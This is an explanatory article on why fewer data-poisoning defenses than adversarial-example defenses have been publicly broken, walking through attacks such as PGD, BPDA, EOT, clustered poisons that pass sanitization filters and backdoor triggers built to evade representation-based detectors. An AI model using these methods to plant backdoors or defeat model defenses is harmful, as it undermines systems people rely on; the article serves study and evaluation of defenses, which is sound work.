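# Why fewer poisoning defenses have been publicly broken than test-time defenses

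## What the two kinds of defense do and what counts as breaking one

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a trained model, while data poisoning alters the data a model learns from. Researchers have proposed many defenses against both. Between 2017 and 2020, a small group of researchers broke a large number of evasion defenses, often several in one paper. The published list of broken poisoning defenses looks much shorter. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sorted more than 70 poisoning defenses for computer vision in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, and their table of broken defenses lists four attack papers, which together cover eight defenses.

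Fewer poisoning defenses than test-time defenses have been publicly broken. This could mean that poisoning defenses work better, that few people have tried to break them, or that some people have broken them and never published the result. Deciding between these explanations requires some care about what each kind of defense is for and which attacks count as breaking it.

### One street-sign classifier, attacked two ways

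Suppose a car maker trains a classifier to read street signs from camera images. Training means feeding a network thousands of labeled photographs and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels. After that, the weights stay fixed and the car maker installs the classifier in its cars.

An evasion attacker targets a classifier that has already been trained. For example, the attacker might change the pixels in a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image that is within a small distance of the original, under some stated measure, and that the classifier gets wrong. In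 much of their testing, no pixel value could change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256.

The standard way to find such an image is projected gradient descent (PGD), and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out the steps. The attacker starts from a random point near the original image and computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the classifier's error would grow if each pixel changed a little. Every pixel then moves a small step in the harmful direction. If the image has drifted past the permitted distance, the attacker pulls it back to the edge, and the cycle repeats, perhaps a thousand times. In symbols, for a per-pixel limit,

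xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

where y is the true label, L the loss, α the step size and Proj the pulling back. The target holds still throughout. The weights do not change while the attacker works, and after any step the attacker can check whether the image already fools the model.

A poisoning attacker works earlier, on the training photographs, which the car maker may have collected from outside sources. Cinà and colleagues sort these attacks by three goals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, uses much the same division.

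The attacker's crudest goal is to reduce the model's overall accuracy. The attacker adds enough bad examples to the training data, such as stop signs labeled as speed limits, to shift the boundary between the two classes, and the model starts to misclassify stop signs in general. A car maker that tests the model before release will probably notice the errors.

A targeted attack tampers with the training data so that the classifier gets one chosen input wrong. For example, the classifier might label the stop sign at the end of the attacker's street as a speed limit sign while still classifying other signs correctly. The attacker doesn't alter the sign itself.

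A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case in which the trigger was a small yellow sticker. To plant this backdoor, the attacker adds the sticker to some of the training photographs, labels them all as speed limit signs whatever they show, and returns them to the training set. The sticker is the only thing in those photographs that fits the label, so the network learns to rely on it. The network then classifies a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign but still recognizes stop signs without it, so tests on ordinary photographs don't reveal the backdoor.

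A person who checked the labels would catch the poisons in that example. Clean-label poisons avoid this because the attacker leaves every label correct and makes only small changes to the images.

Backdoor and evasion attacks are easy to confuse because in both the attacker changes the image at test time. An evasion attacker computes the change against a finished model, usually for one image, while a backdoor attacker has to choose the trigger before training starts and needs it to work on many images. To find the best possible poison, an attacker has to predict the model that training on it will produce. This problem is known as bilevel optimization, and solving it takes a lot of computation.

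### What the defenses do

A test-time defense is meant to keep the sign classifier accurate on adversarial examples. The car maker can use adversarial training, which runs PGD during training and teaches the network to classify the resulting images correctly. Other defenses clean each image before classifying it, for instance by compressing it. Some add randomness so that the attacker cannot plan against one fixed model, and others try to detect and reject altered images.

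Poisoning defenses fall into three broad families, according to where the defender steps in.

**Data filtering** removes suspicious examples before the final training run. The rationale, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that poisons must differ from the other training data to have any effect. In Spectral Signatures, the defender examines a trained network's internal representations of the images, looks for directions along which they vary abnormally, and removes the images that lie far along those directions.

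**Robust training** limits how much any one example can affect the model, without changing the data. The defender might split the training set into many small parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote, so that an attacker has to corrupt many parts to change the result. Some voting schemes come with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, which makes them certified defenses.

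**Inspection and repair** starts from a trained model that may already contain a backdoor. In Neural Cleanse, for example, the defender computes for each class the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. If the speed-limit class needs only a tiny patch while the other classes need large changes, the patch is probably the trigger, and the defender can retrain the model to ignore it. In fine-pruning, which requires no guess about the trigger, the defender removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that those neurons contain the backdoor, and then trains the model a little more on clean data.

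A few backdoor defenses run while the model is in use. With STRIP, the defender blends each incoming image with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same, as it would if the image contained a trigger. STRIP is still a poisoning defense because it looks for a backdoor that an attacker planted earlier.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. Nearly 60% of the defenses acted on a trained model, 33% acted during training, and fewer than 5% acted on the data before training. Someone who filters data faces an attacker who supplied some of that data, while someone who inspects a downloaded model may face an attacker who ran the entire training process. So an attack that defeats Neural Cleanse is weak evidence about Spectral Signatures, and weaker still about voting.

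### When an attack counts as a break

Every claim of protection rests on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A break is a published demonstration that a defense fails to provide its claimed protection under its own threat model. The most important attacks are adaptive attacks, which Athalye and colleagues describe as attacks built after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. Running an existing attack against a new defense without adapting it to that defense does not count as an adaptive attack.

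*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a poisoning defense that adds a decoy branch to the network. The decoy is meant to absorb the backdoor early in training and leave the main branch clean, which depends on the network learning the poisoned images quickly. An adaptive attacker, who knows this, can use a surrogate model (one that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's) to optimize the poisons to be slow to learn, so that the backdoor ends up in the main branch.

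Knowing the defense means somewhat different things in the two fields. The test-time defenses that Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues attacked were all claimed to hold against an attacker who has the model's weights. A poisoner cannot have the weights, because the model has not been trained yet. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) follows a common convention in assuming that the adaptive attacker can see the whole training set and knows the defense, but can influence training only through the injected examples.

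A break can also be partial, leaving some of the claimed protection, or complete, leaving essentially none. Athalye and colleagues completely broke a test-time defense that randomly resized and padded each image before classification. The strongest attack its developers tried had left 32.8% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0.0% within a per-pixel limit of 0.031. They only partially broke Defense-GAN, which uses an image-generating network to clean the input. Their attack on it succeeded on only 45% of attempts.

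A defense can keep some accuracy under attack and still be completely broken, though, if it does no better than its baseline. Another defense in their set, which combined adversarial training with a special encoding of the pixels, had a claimed accuracy of 80% under attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the model less robust. Tramèr and colleagues likewise did not insist on reducing accuracy to zero, but they reported that most of the thirteen defenses they studied ended up no better than an undefended or baseline model.

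The main measure of a backdoor attack is its success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A complete break returns that rate to roughly its level without the defense, and a partial break raises it only part of the way. Accuracy on clean inputs must also stay high, or the victim will notice something is wrong.

Some attacks succeed only under a changed threat model. If a paper claims that its filter protects a model when up to 1% of the data is poison, an attack with 10% poison does not refute that claim, and neither does one that requires control of the training code. Athalye and colleagues ask researchers who change the assumptions to say so openly, so that readers know the original claims still stand. Such results can be useful, especially where the original assumptions were unrealistic, but they should be counted separately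 from breaks. Athalye and colleagues also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a model is not more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. By that standard, an attack that works is still a break even if it is slow and needs a lot of computing power.

One working attack refutes a defense, but no number of failed attacks can prove it safe. A defense with no published break may be robust, or nobody may have tested it thoroughly.

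### From attacks to a published list

A defense reaches the public list of broken ones only after several things have happened: someone proposed it, someone seriously attacked it, the attack worked, and the attacker published. So, for either field,

**published breaks = defenses proposed × share seriously attacked × share of those that fall × share of successes published**

A defense has been "seriously attacked" if someone competent built an adaptive attack against it and stayed within the threat model. The defense's own authors may not meet that standard even when they try. Nearly all of the thirteen defenses in the study by Tramèr and colleagues came with some adaptive testing, but outsiders broke all of them. Three of the four papers in the table by Cinà and colleagues broke Neural Cleanse, and they add only one broken defense to the total because the formula counts defenses rather than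 attack papers.

The numbers below are invented, to show how the factors combine.

| Invented figures | Test-time defenses | Poisoning defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Share seriously attacked | 40% | 10% |
| Share of those that fall | 90% | 90% |
| Share of successes published | 90% | 50% |
| Published breaks | about 32 | 4.5 |

About seven times as many test-time defenses as poisoning defenses have been publicly broken, even though the two kinds are equally weak. The whole gap arises because four times as many test-time defenses were attacked, and successful attacks on them were 1.8 times as likely to be published.

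Suppose instead that the invented poisoning figures match those for test-time defenses in two respects, with 40% of defenses seriously attacked and 90% of successful attacks published, but that only 12.5% of the attacked defenses are broken. The result is again 4.5 published breaks, but in this case the poisoning defenses are much sturdier. The two cases can't be distinguished by the count of breaks alone. Only the share of attacked defenses that are broken measures sturdiness, and estimating it requires a record of attempts, including failed ones. Even that record may mislead, because attackers tend to pick defenses that look weak, and the share broken among those will overstate the share that would be broken among all defenses.

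### The candidate explanations

The simplest explanation would be that fewer poisoning defenses have been proposed, so there are fewer to break. The other explanations concern what happens after a defense is proposed.

If poisoning defenses are sturdier by design, a smaller share of those attacked will be broken. The order of moves also affects that share, regardless of how good the design is. An evasion attacker acts after seeing the finished, defended model, while a poisoner commits the data first and the defender can respond to it during or after training. A mediocre poisoning defense might survive because the defender moves second.

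Testing a poisoning attack generally requires training a model on the poisoned data, whereas testing an evasion attack only requires running a model. This extra work mainly reduces the share of defenses that are seriously attacked. It can also reduce the share of attacked defenses that are broken, since a researcher who can make only a few attempts may give up on a defense that a few more would have broken. The lack of a mass re-evaluation also reduces the share seriously attacked, because a team that sets out to test a dozen defenses reaches some that nobody would have attacked individually.

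When researchers have little incentive to publish breaks, they publish a smaller share of the ones they find. They probably also seriously attack a smaller share of defenses, since people seldom spend months on work they expect no venue to accept.

Disputes over what an attacker may know are harder to classify because they can affect both the share of defenses that are broken and the share of successful attacks that are published. An attack that relies on knowledge of the defense counts as a break only if the threat model grants the attacker that knowledge. A reviewer may also reject a paper describing a successful attack because the attacker knew too much.

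## How test-time defenses were broken from 2017 to 2020

Three studies, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, each attacked every test-time defense in a set and reported all the results, including those for defenses that held. Of the 32 defenses in the three sets, 30 were broken at least in part.

### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 researchers had mostly failed to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly, and several groups had turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten schemes from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Some used a second neural network to tell altered images from natural ones, while others tested for statistical differences between the two. Carlini and Wagner selected the papers by date, so they had not singled out the weakest targets.

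Carlini and Wagner tested each of ten detectors against three attackers. The first didn't know the detector existed, the second knew how the defender had trained it but had to practice on a substitute, and the third had its weights. Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors did much worse than their developers believed. Against the third, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

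One of the detectors worked by training the classifier to put adversarial images in an extra class. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the network with the extra class, and it succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured as Euclidean distance, rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another scheme used a separate network as its detector, so Carlini and Wagner combined the scores of both networks into one function, which let a single search find images that fooled both. The detectors had learned to recognize adversarial images that weren't designed to evade them.

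### Nine defenses at one conference in 2018

Athalye and colleagues also had little freedom to pick weak targets. They examined every defense at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that was claimed to withstand an attacker with the model's weights but had no proof. Nine papers qualified, although the developers of one, a detection method, said it was not intended as a defense. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that PGD failed because the gradient gave it no useful direction, even though adversarial examples still existed nearby. The team completely broke six of the seven and partially broke the other.

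They found three ways in which a defense can make its gradient useless, and a way around each.

A defense has shattered gradients when one of its steps has no usable derivative. In many defenses this step is a preprocessor g, which cleans the image before an ordinary classifier f labels it, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). Suppose g rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so changing one to the other has no effect on the output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole model is the gradient of f, taken at g(x), multiplied by the derivative of g. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero too and PGD stays at its starting point.

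But the preprocessor has to leave the image looking much as it did, or the classifier could not read it. So g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x is 1. The attacker can therefore put 1 in place of the derivative of g, which gives, at an image x̂,

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image forward through the real preprocessor and classifier, then computes the gradient backward as if the preprocessor were absent. Athalye and colleagues named this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The steps are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them, but on average they lead toward an adversarial example. If the non-differentiable component's output is not close to its input, the attacker replaces the component with a smooth function that approximates it, but only on the backward pass. When the team also used the replacement on the forward pass, the attack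 became many times weaker or failed.

One of the nine papers proposed several transformations of this kind, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from patches of clean photographs. Its strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy in the developers' tests, but BPDA, combined where necessary with averaging over the randomness, reduced that to 0%. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more typical of the training data, and its accuracy dropped from a claimed 46% to 9%.

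Randomized defenses cause a different problem. The gradient changes from run to run, and a step based on a single run mostly follows the noise. To attack a model that applies a random transformation t to its input, the attacker averages the gradient over k draws:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ f(tᵢ(x))

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Stochastic activation pruning, for example, randomly switches off some of the network's neurons each time it classifies an image. Its developers had tested it only against single-step gradient attacks. Athalye and colleagues used EOT with k = 10 and repaired a numerical instability in the gradient computation, which reduced the defended network's accuracy to 0% at a per-pixel limit of 0.031.

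In the remaining cases, the defense runs an optimization loop g on the image before classifying it. The gradient through such a loop is a product of many terms, so it tends to vanish or explode. The attacker avoids differentiating through the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop does not change, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then searching over z. For Defense-GAN, this search showed that adversarial examples exist among the images its generator can produce. The actual defense is imprecise, however, and slightly changes even those images, so the attackers had to fall back on BPDA and broke the defense only partially.

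### Thirteen defenses with adaptive tests of their own

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses that their own developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These shares appear to come from the sets of papers that the three studies attacked, so each is based on roughly ten defenses. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) reports that three of the thirteen papers in the 2020 set had no adaptive attack.

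Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined. They chose defenses that had been accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences and that each illustrated a different idea, and they reported on every one they chose.

The developers' own tests failed partly because they tended to take an attack that had beaten an earlier defense and reuse it without adapting it to the new one. *The Odds are Odd*, one of the thirteen defenses, adds random noise to each image and rejects the image if the classifier's scores shift too much. Its developers knew that the noise would confuse PGD, so they averaged over it with EOT, but the attack still mostly failed, and they claimed to detect 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD pushes the classifier's error as high as it can, which produces images that the classifier labels with abnormal confidence. The detector can recognize that confidence,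 and averaging over the noise did not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The detector in its simplest form then caught 17% of the images, and once they averaged this new objective over the noise, it caught none.

Their attack on the k-Winners-Take-All defense illustrates the whole process. An ordinary network sets each neuron's negative outputs to zero. This defense instead keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which outputs are kept, which makes the network's final output jump. The developers designed it this way to deprive attackers of a usable gradient. They claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, for a model that combined the defense with adversarial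 training, when attackers could change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031).

The developers had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps. They had also tried adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the network, a test that *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise rates as weak. Tramèr and colleagues began by running PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped around without improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. Next they plotted the loss along a random direction from a clean image, changing the image by no more than 0.1%. The loss stayed flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again. The gradient at any point described only the flat stretch around it, not the jumps that an attack would have to use.

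So they averaged over a wider area. At each step they drew random perturbations δ, with a standard deviation of 8/255, and followed

g(x) ∝ Σ [∇L(x + δ, y) + ∇L(x − δ, y)]

using 20,000 perturbed copies of the image per step, for 100 steps. Accuracy fell from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training on its own would have kept far more than that, so the added component had made the model worse.

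Carlini found it discouraging that these failures resembled the earlier ones. Several of the papers had argued at length that their results did not come from gradients that were hard to follow, and he thought all of them were wrong.

### An automated re-evaluation

Hand-built attacks take skill and time. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to test how well a fixed procedure could do instead. AutoAttack runs four attacks on a model and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

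One of the PGD versions also replaces the usual loss. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the standard loss can round to zero, and PGD appears to fail. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing all its class scores by a constant leaves every prediction the same, yet it was enough to make PGD work much better. Their replacement loss is

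DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the true class, max z_i is the highest score among the others, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so a defense gains nothing from inflated confidence.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without randomness, all but one had lower accuracy than their papers reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. In a separate test, all nine randomized models also scored below their reported accuracy, seven of them by more than 10 points.

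If a defense counts as broken when its accuracy drops by more than roughly 10 points, AutoAttack broke 13 of 49 models, or about 27%, while Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses in their study. Part of the difference is that many of the 49 models were variants of adversarial training, whose reported accuracy was not much exaggerated. The rest is that AutoAttack does not adapt to each defense, so its count is a lower bound on how many can be broken. It reduced the accuracy of one k-Winners-Take-All model from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through random search. The attack that Tramèr and colleagues built for the same defense reduced accuracy to almost zero, which supports their view that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

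A minimum test that takes little effort to run is still useful. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. A developer who claims an unusual result on a standard benchmark can therefore expect readers to compare it with the leaderboard.

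### Why so many could fall together

The most important reason these defenses were broken was that many of them shared a flaw. Once Athalye and colleagues had worked out how to get past obfuscated gradients, the same few techniques applied to seven defenses that looked unrelated. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had less in common, and no single attack would have beaten them all. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues needed only to choose better among known tools.

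The developers' claims also took the same form, which helped attackers. Five of the nine defenses in the 2018 study used CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel limit of 0.031, and all nine were meant to withstand an attacker who had the model's weights. An attacker could move from one defense to the next without working out what its developers claimed, and the results were easy to compare.

When the 2018 study came out, the developers of only four of the nine defenses had released complete code. Athalye and colleagues reimplemented the defenses and published that code with their attacks. By 2020 the code for all thirteen defenses was public or available on request. Croce and Hein used the developers' own trained models where they could get them, but several developers did not reply or could not supply one.

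Finally, all these attacks ran against an already trained model, so the attackers could revise a failed attack and try again without training anything. The attack on k-Winners-Take-All computed about two million gradients per image (20,000 at each of 100 steps), all from the same network.

### The defenses that held

Only two of the 32 defenses in the three studies kept their claimed protection, and both were forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues chooses the network's weights θ by solving

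min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and training performs the outer minimization. Adversarial training does not interfere with the gradient, so attacks on the finished model work as intended. They succeed on many images, but not much more often than the developers reported. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack later lowered the model's accuracy under attack from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%, a small drop compared with those of most other defenses.

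The other survivor, cascade adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at a limit of 0.015, and the attackers measured 15%. Madry and colleagues' model kept over 70% at the same limit. The claim for cascade training held up because its developers had tested it with a strong attack and reported the poor result. A defense's claim can therefore hold up when the defense offers little protection. Even Madry and colleagues' model misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 images under attack at the usual limit. Athalye and colleagues add that adversarial training is hard to scale to large image collections, and that training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others.

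In Croce and Hein's tests, the most robust models were again variants of adversarial training. The best of them used extra training data and kept 59.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Certified defenses also held up, as they should if their proofs are correct. The most robust model on MNIST had a proof that its accuracy could not fall below 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%.

### After 2020

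Developers were still making the same mistakes in 2024. That year the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, accepted Sabre, a defense that cleans each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Sabre's developers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defense. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced this result to one line of the evaluation code. The line applied BPDA to a preprocessor that was already differentiable, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. When Carlini removed BPDA, accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

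The developers responded with three revised versions that added components their paper had not described. Carlini broke each with a similarly small edit. In one version, the gradient of a rounding function pointed away from the adversarial examples. For the last version, he put a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, and accuracy fell to 4%. He broke one revision on the day the developers finished releasing it, which illustrates how quickly an attacker can test a finished model.

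Readers could have spotted the problem with the Sabre defense without running any code. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), Carlini points out that Sabre's developers claimed over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. Such an attacker can turn any digit into the same gray square, so no classifier can get more than about 10% right on ten classes. The Sabre paper also reported higher accuracy under attack than without an attack. The developers replied that their method removes noise from the images. Carlini answered that, if so, leaving the image alone would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used. The developers had not run an adaptive attack, so the progress up to 2020 had not reached every paper.

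Carlini, who took part in all three of the earlier re-evaluations, says that he alone has broken more than 30 published defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also reports that later analysis showed over thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. The team searched roughly ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might concern defenses against adversarial examples, of which they confirmed 211 as distinct defenses with public code. Even if the true number of broken defenses were twice as high, most of those 211 would have no published break. The record of broken test-time defenses looks long because experts broke nearly every defense they seriously attacked, even though they attacked only a minority.

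The team built its benchmark to test whether AI agents could take over some of this work. They could run the code from only 46 of the 211 papers, which gave them 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified defenses from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a model's accuracy to less than half its normal level. The best single agent on real research code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 11 of the 51 implementations, while another agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defenses. In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that an ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the simplified ones.

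These percentages are weak evidence of how robust the defenses are. The best agent got only 31 of the 51 implementations to run in the form it needed and obtained usable gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. The successful attacks aren't definitive breaks either, since the team warns that it may have simplified or misconfigured some defenses.

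The agents in those tests ran on models from early 2025 or before, so the success rates are probably out of date. *Claudini* (2026) describes newer agents that used language models' weights to devise attacks on them. These attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. In *AutoDojo* (2026), automated attacks on ten defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) often had far higher success rates than fixed tests had suggested, although some defenses still gave real protection.

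## Which poisoning defenses have been broken, and how

Researchers have broken at least ten poisoning defenses with attacks that stayed within the defense's own threat model. The count rises to 28 if it includes attacks that required extra powers and defenses that failed only some of their tests. Two papers account for nine of the ten, and the attacks in both exploited the defender's assumption that poisoned examples would look different from clean ones.

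### Filters that remove outliers

Data sanitization means discarding the most unusual training examples and training on the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attacked five such filters. One test case was a spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from Enron, with each email reduced to word counts. The attacker could add 3% more emails, about 124, and wanted the classifier to make as many mistakes as possible. The defender gave each email an anomaly score, threw out the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trained a linear classifier on the rest.

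The five filters differ in how they compute the score:

- The L2 filter uses the distance from the average of the example's class.
- The slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.
- The loss filter uses the error on that example of a model trained on all the data.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions in which the data vary most, and measures how much of the example lies outside them.
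- The k-NN filter uses the distance to the fifth nearest neighbor.

Every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried against these filters failed, because a poisoned email far from all the others is easy to spot. They therefore placed the poisoned emails close together. If the attacker divides the 124 emails between two spots, one in each class, each poisoned email has dozens of near-identical neighbors. Its distance to the fifth nearest is then almost zero, so the k-NN filter rates it as normal. The cluster can also defeat the SVD filter by pulling one of the main directions toward itself. The loss filter is vulnerable too, because fitting sixty copies of an odd email reduces the model's total error much more than fitting one, and once the model fits the copies, the error on each is low.

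Clustering the poison could have made it less damaging. Koh and colleagues proved that, for the common types of two-class linear classifier, it doesn't. If any set of poisoned points inside a fixed permitted region can make the defender learn certain weights, then copies of just two points, one per class, can do the same, provided that the region for each class is convex. The reason is roughly that training stops at weights θ where the gradients from all the examples cancel:

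Σ ∇L(θ; clean examples) + Σ ∇L(θ; poisoned examples) = 0

(This leaves out the usual penalty on large weights.) The poison affects the result only through its sum, and two well-chosen points, each copied the right number of times, can produce the same sum as a hundred scattered ones. The attacker can add a little noise to each copy so that a defender can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

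Clustering the poisoned points does not get them past the L2 and slab filters, because 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. Koh and colleagues therefore searched only for points that both filters would accept. For two of their three attacks, they first picked "decoy" weights that do badly on the test emails but fit most of the clean training data. They then looked for poisoned points that would make training produce those weights. The decoy weights also let them estimate in advance which points the loss filter would keep.

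Koh and colleagues designed each attack to evade all five filters at once, then ran it against each filter separately. Even with the filter that worked best, the error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on a set of IMDB film reviews. Clustering was essential to the attacks. Without it, one of them raised the Enron error to no more than 11% against the loss and SVD filters.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, which is a lot of knowledge. However, the strongest attack still raised the Enron error to 19% when the attacker didn't know the test set. A more serious limitation is that all the models were linear, so the results don't directly apply to deep networks. The five filters were also generic versions of published ideas, not the original developers' code.

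### Filters that compare internal representations

With deep networks, defenders usually look for outliers in the network's internal representations instead of in the raw data. A backdoored network classifies stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, but its internal representations of them still differ from those of real speed-limit signs. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering both rely on this difference. Activation Clustering splits the representations of each class into two groups and checks whether one of them contains the poison.

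Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, trained a network to hide the difference. They added a second network, called a discriminator, that looks at the internal representation of each image and guesses whether the image has a trigger. The main network then learns to minimize

L(f(x), y) − λ · L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the ordinary classification error, with y set to the attacker's chosen label on images with the trigger. In the second term, H(x) is the internal representation, D is the discriminator's prediction, B(x) is 1 if the image has the trigger and 0 if not, and L_D is the discriminator's error. Because of the minus sign, the main network's loss falls as the discriminator's error rises. After enough training, clean and poisoned images have very similar internal representations.

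Tan and Shokri introduced a backdoor attack that poisoned 5% of the training images with a small white square. On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the new attack still succeeded 97.3% of the time. Against Activation Clustering, the rates were 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor and 96.2% for the new attack. They also attacked the pruning step of Neural Cleanse, in which the defender removes the neurons that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger. They gave the defender the exact trigger, which in practice the defender would have to estimate. On CIFAR-10, the defender could still remove the backdoor only by pruning so many neurons that accuracy fell to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

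Only the attack on pruning was clearly within the defense's threat model, because pruning is meant to repair models that an attacker may have trained. A defender who uses Spectral Signatures or Activation Clustering trains the network herself, and Tan and Shokri's attacker needs to control that training. Their results for these two filters therefore cover the case where the defender analyzes her data with a network supplied by the attacker, which neither method requires.

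Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) removed this objection in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* with an attack that uses only poisoned data. They attacked Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and two newer filters of the same kind, SCAn and SPECTRE.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the mislabeled images teach the network to rely on the trigger alone. This produces an internal signal so strong that the poisoned images form a separate cluster, which makes them detectable. Qi and colleagues added a second group of images that have the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the street-sign example, some photographs with the yellow sticker would be labeled "speed limit" and others would be correctly labeled "stop" or "yield." The network then has to combine the sticker with other details of the image, and the poisoned images no longer form a separate cluster.

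These correctly labeled images also weaken the backdoor, because they teach the network that the trigger often doesn't change the label. Qi and colleagues compensated by using a weaker trigger in training than at test time. In one version, the trigger is a picture blended into the image. They cut the picture into 16 pieces and put a random half of them in each training image at 15% opacity, then used the whole picture at 20% opacity to attack the finished model. In another version, each poisoned training image has one of four faint patches, and the test image has two of them at full opacity. Varying the trigger also spreads out the network's internal representations of the poisoned images.

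The attacks needed only 150 mislabeled images, about 0.3% of CIFAR-10's training set, plus 150 or 300 correctly labeled ones. SPECTRE had caught at least 96% of the poison from each of six earlier attacks, but it caught 7% of the mislabeled images from the blended version and none from the patch version. Judged by attack success rates, the attacks almost completely broke all four defenses. After the defender filtered the data and retrained, the blended trigger succeeded on 62% to 78% of test images, depending on the filter, compared with 76.5% without a defense. The patches succeeded on 93% to 97.5%, compared with 97.5% without a defense.

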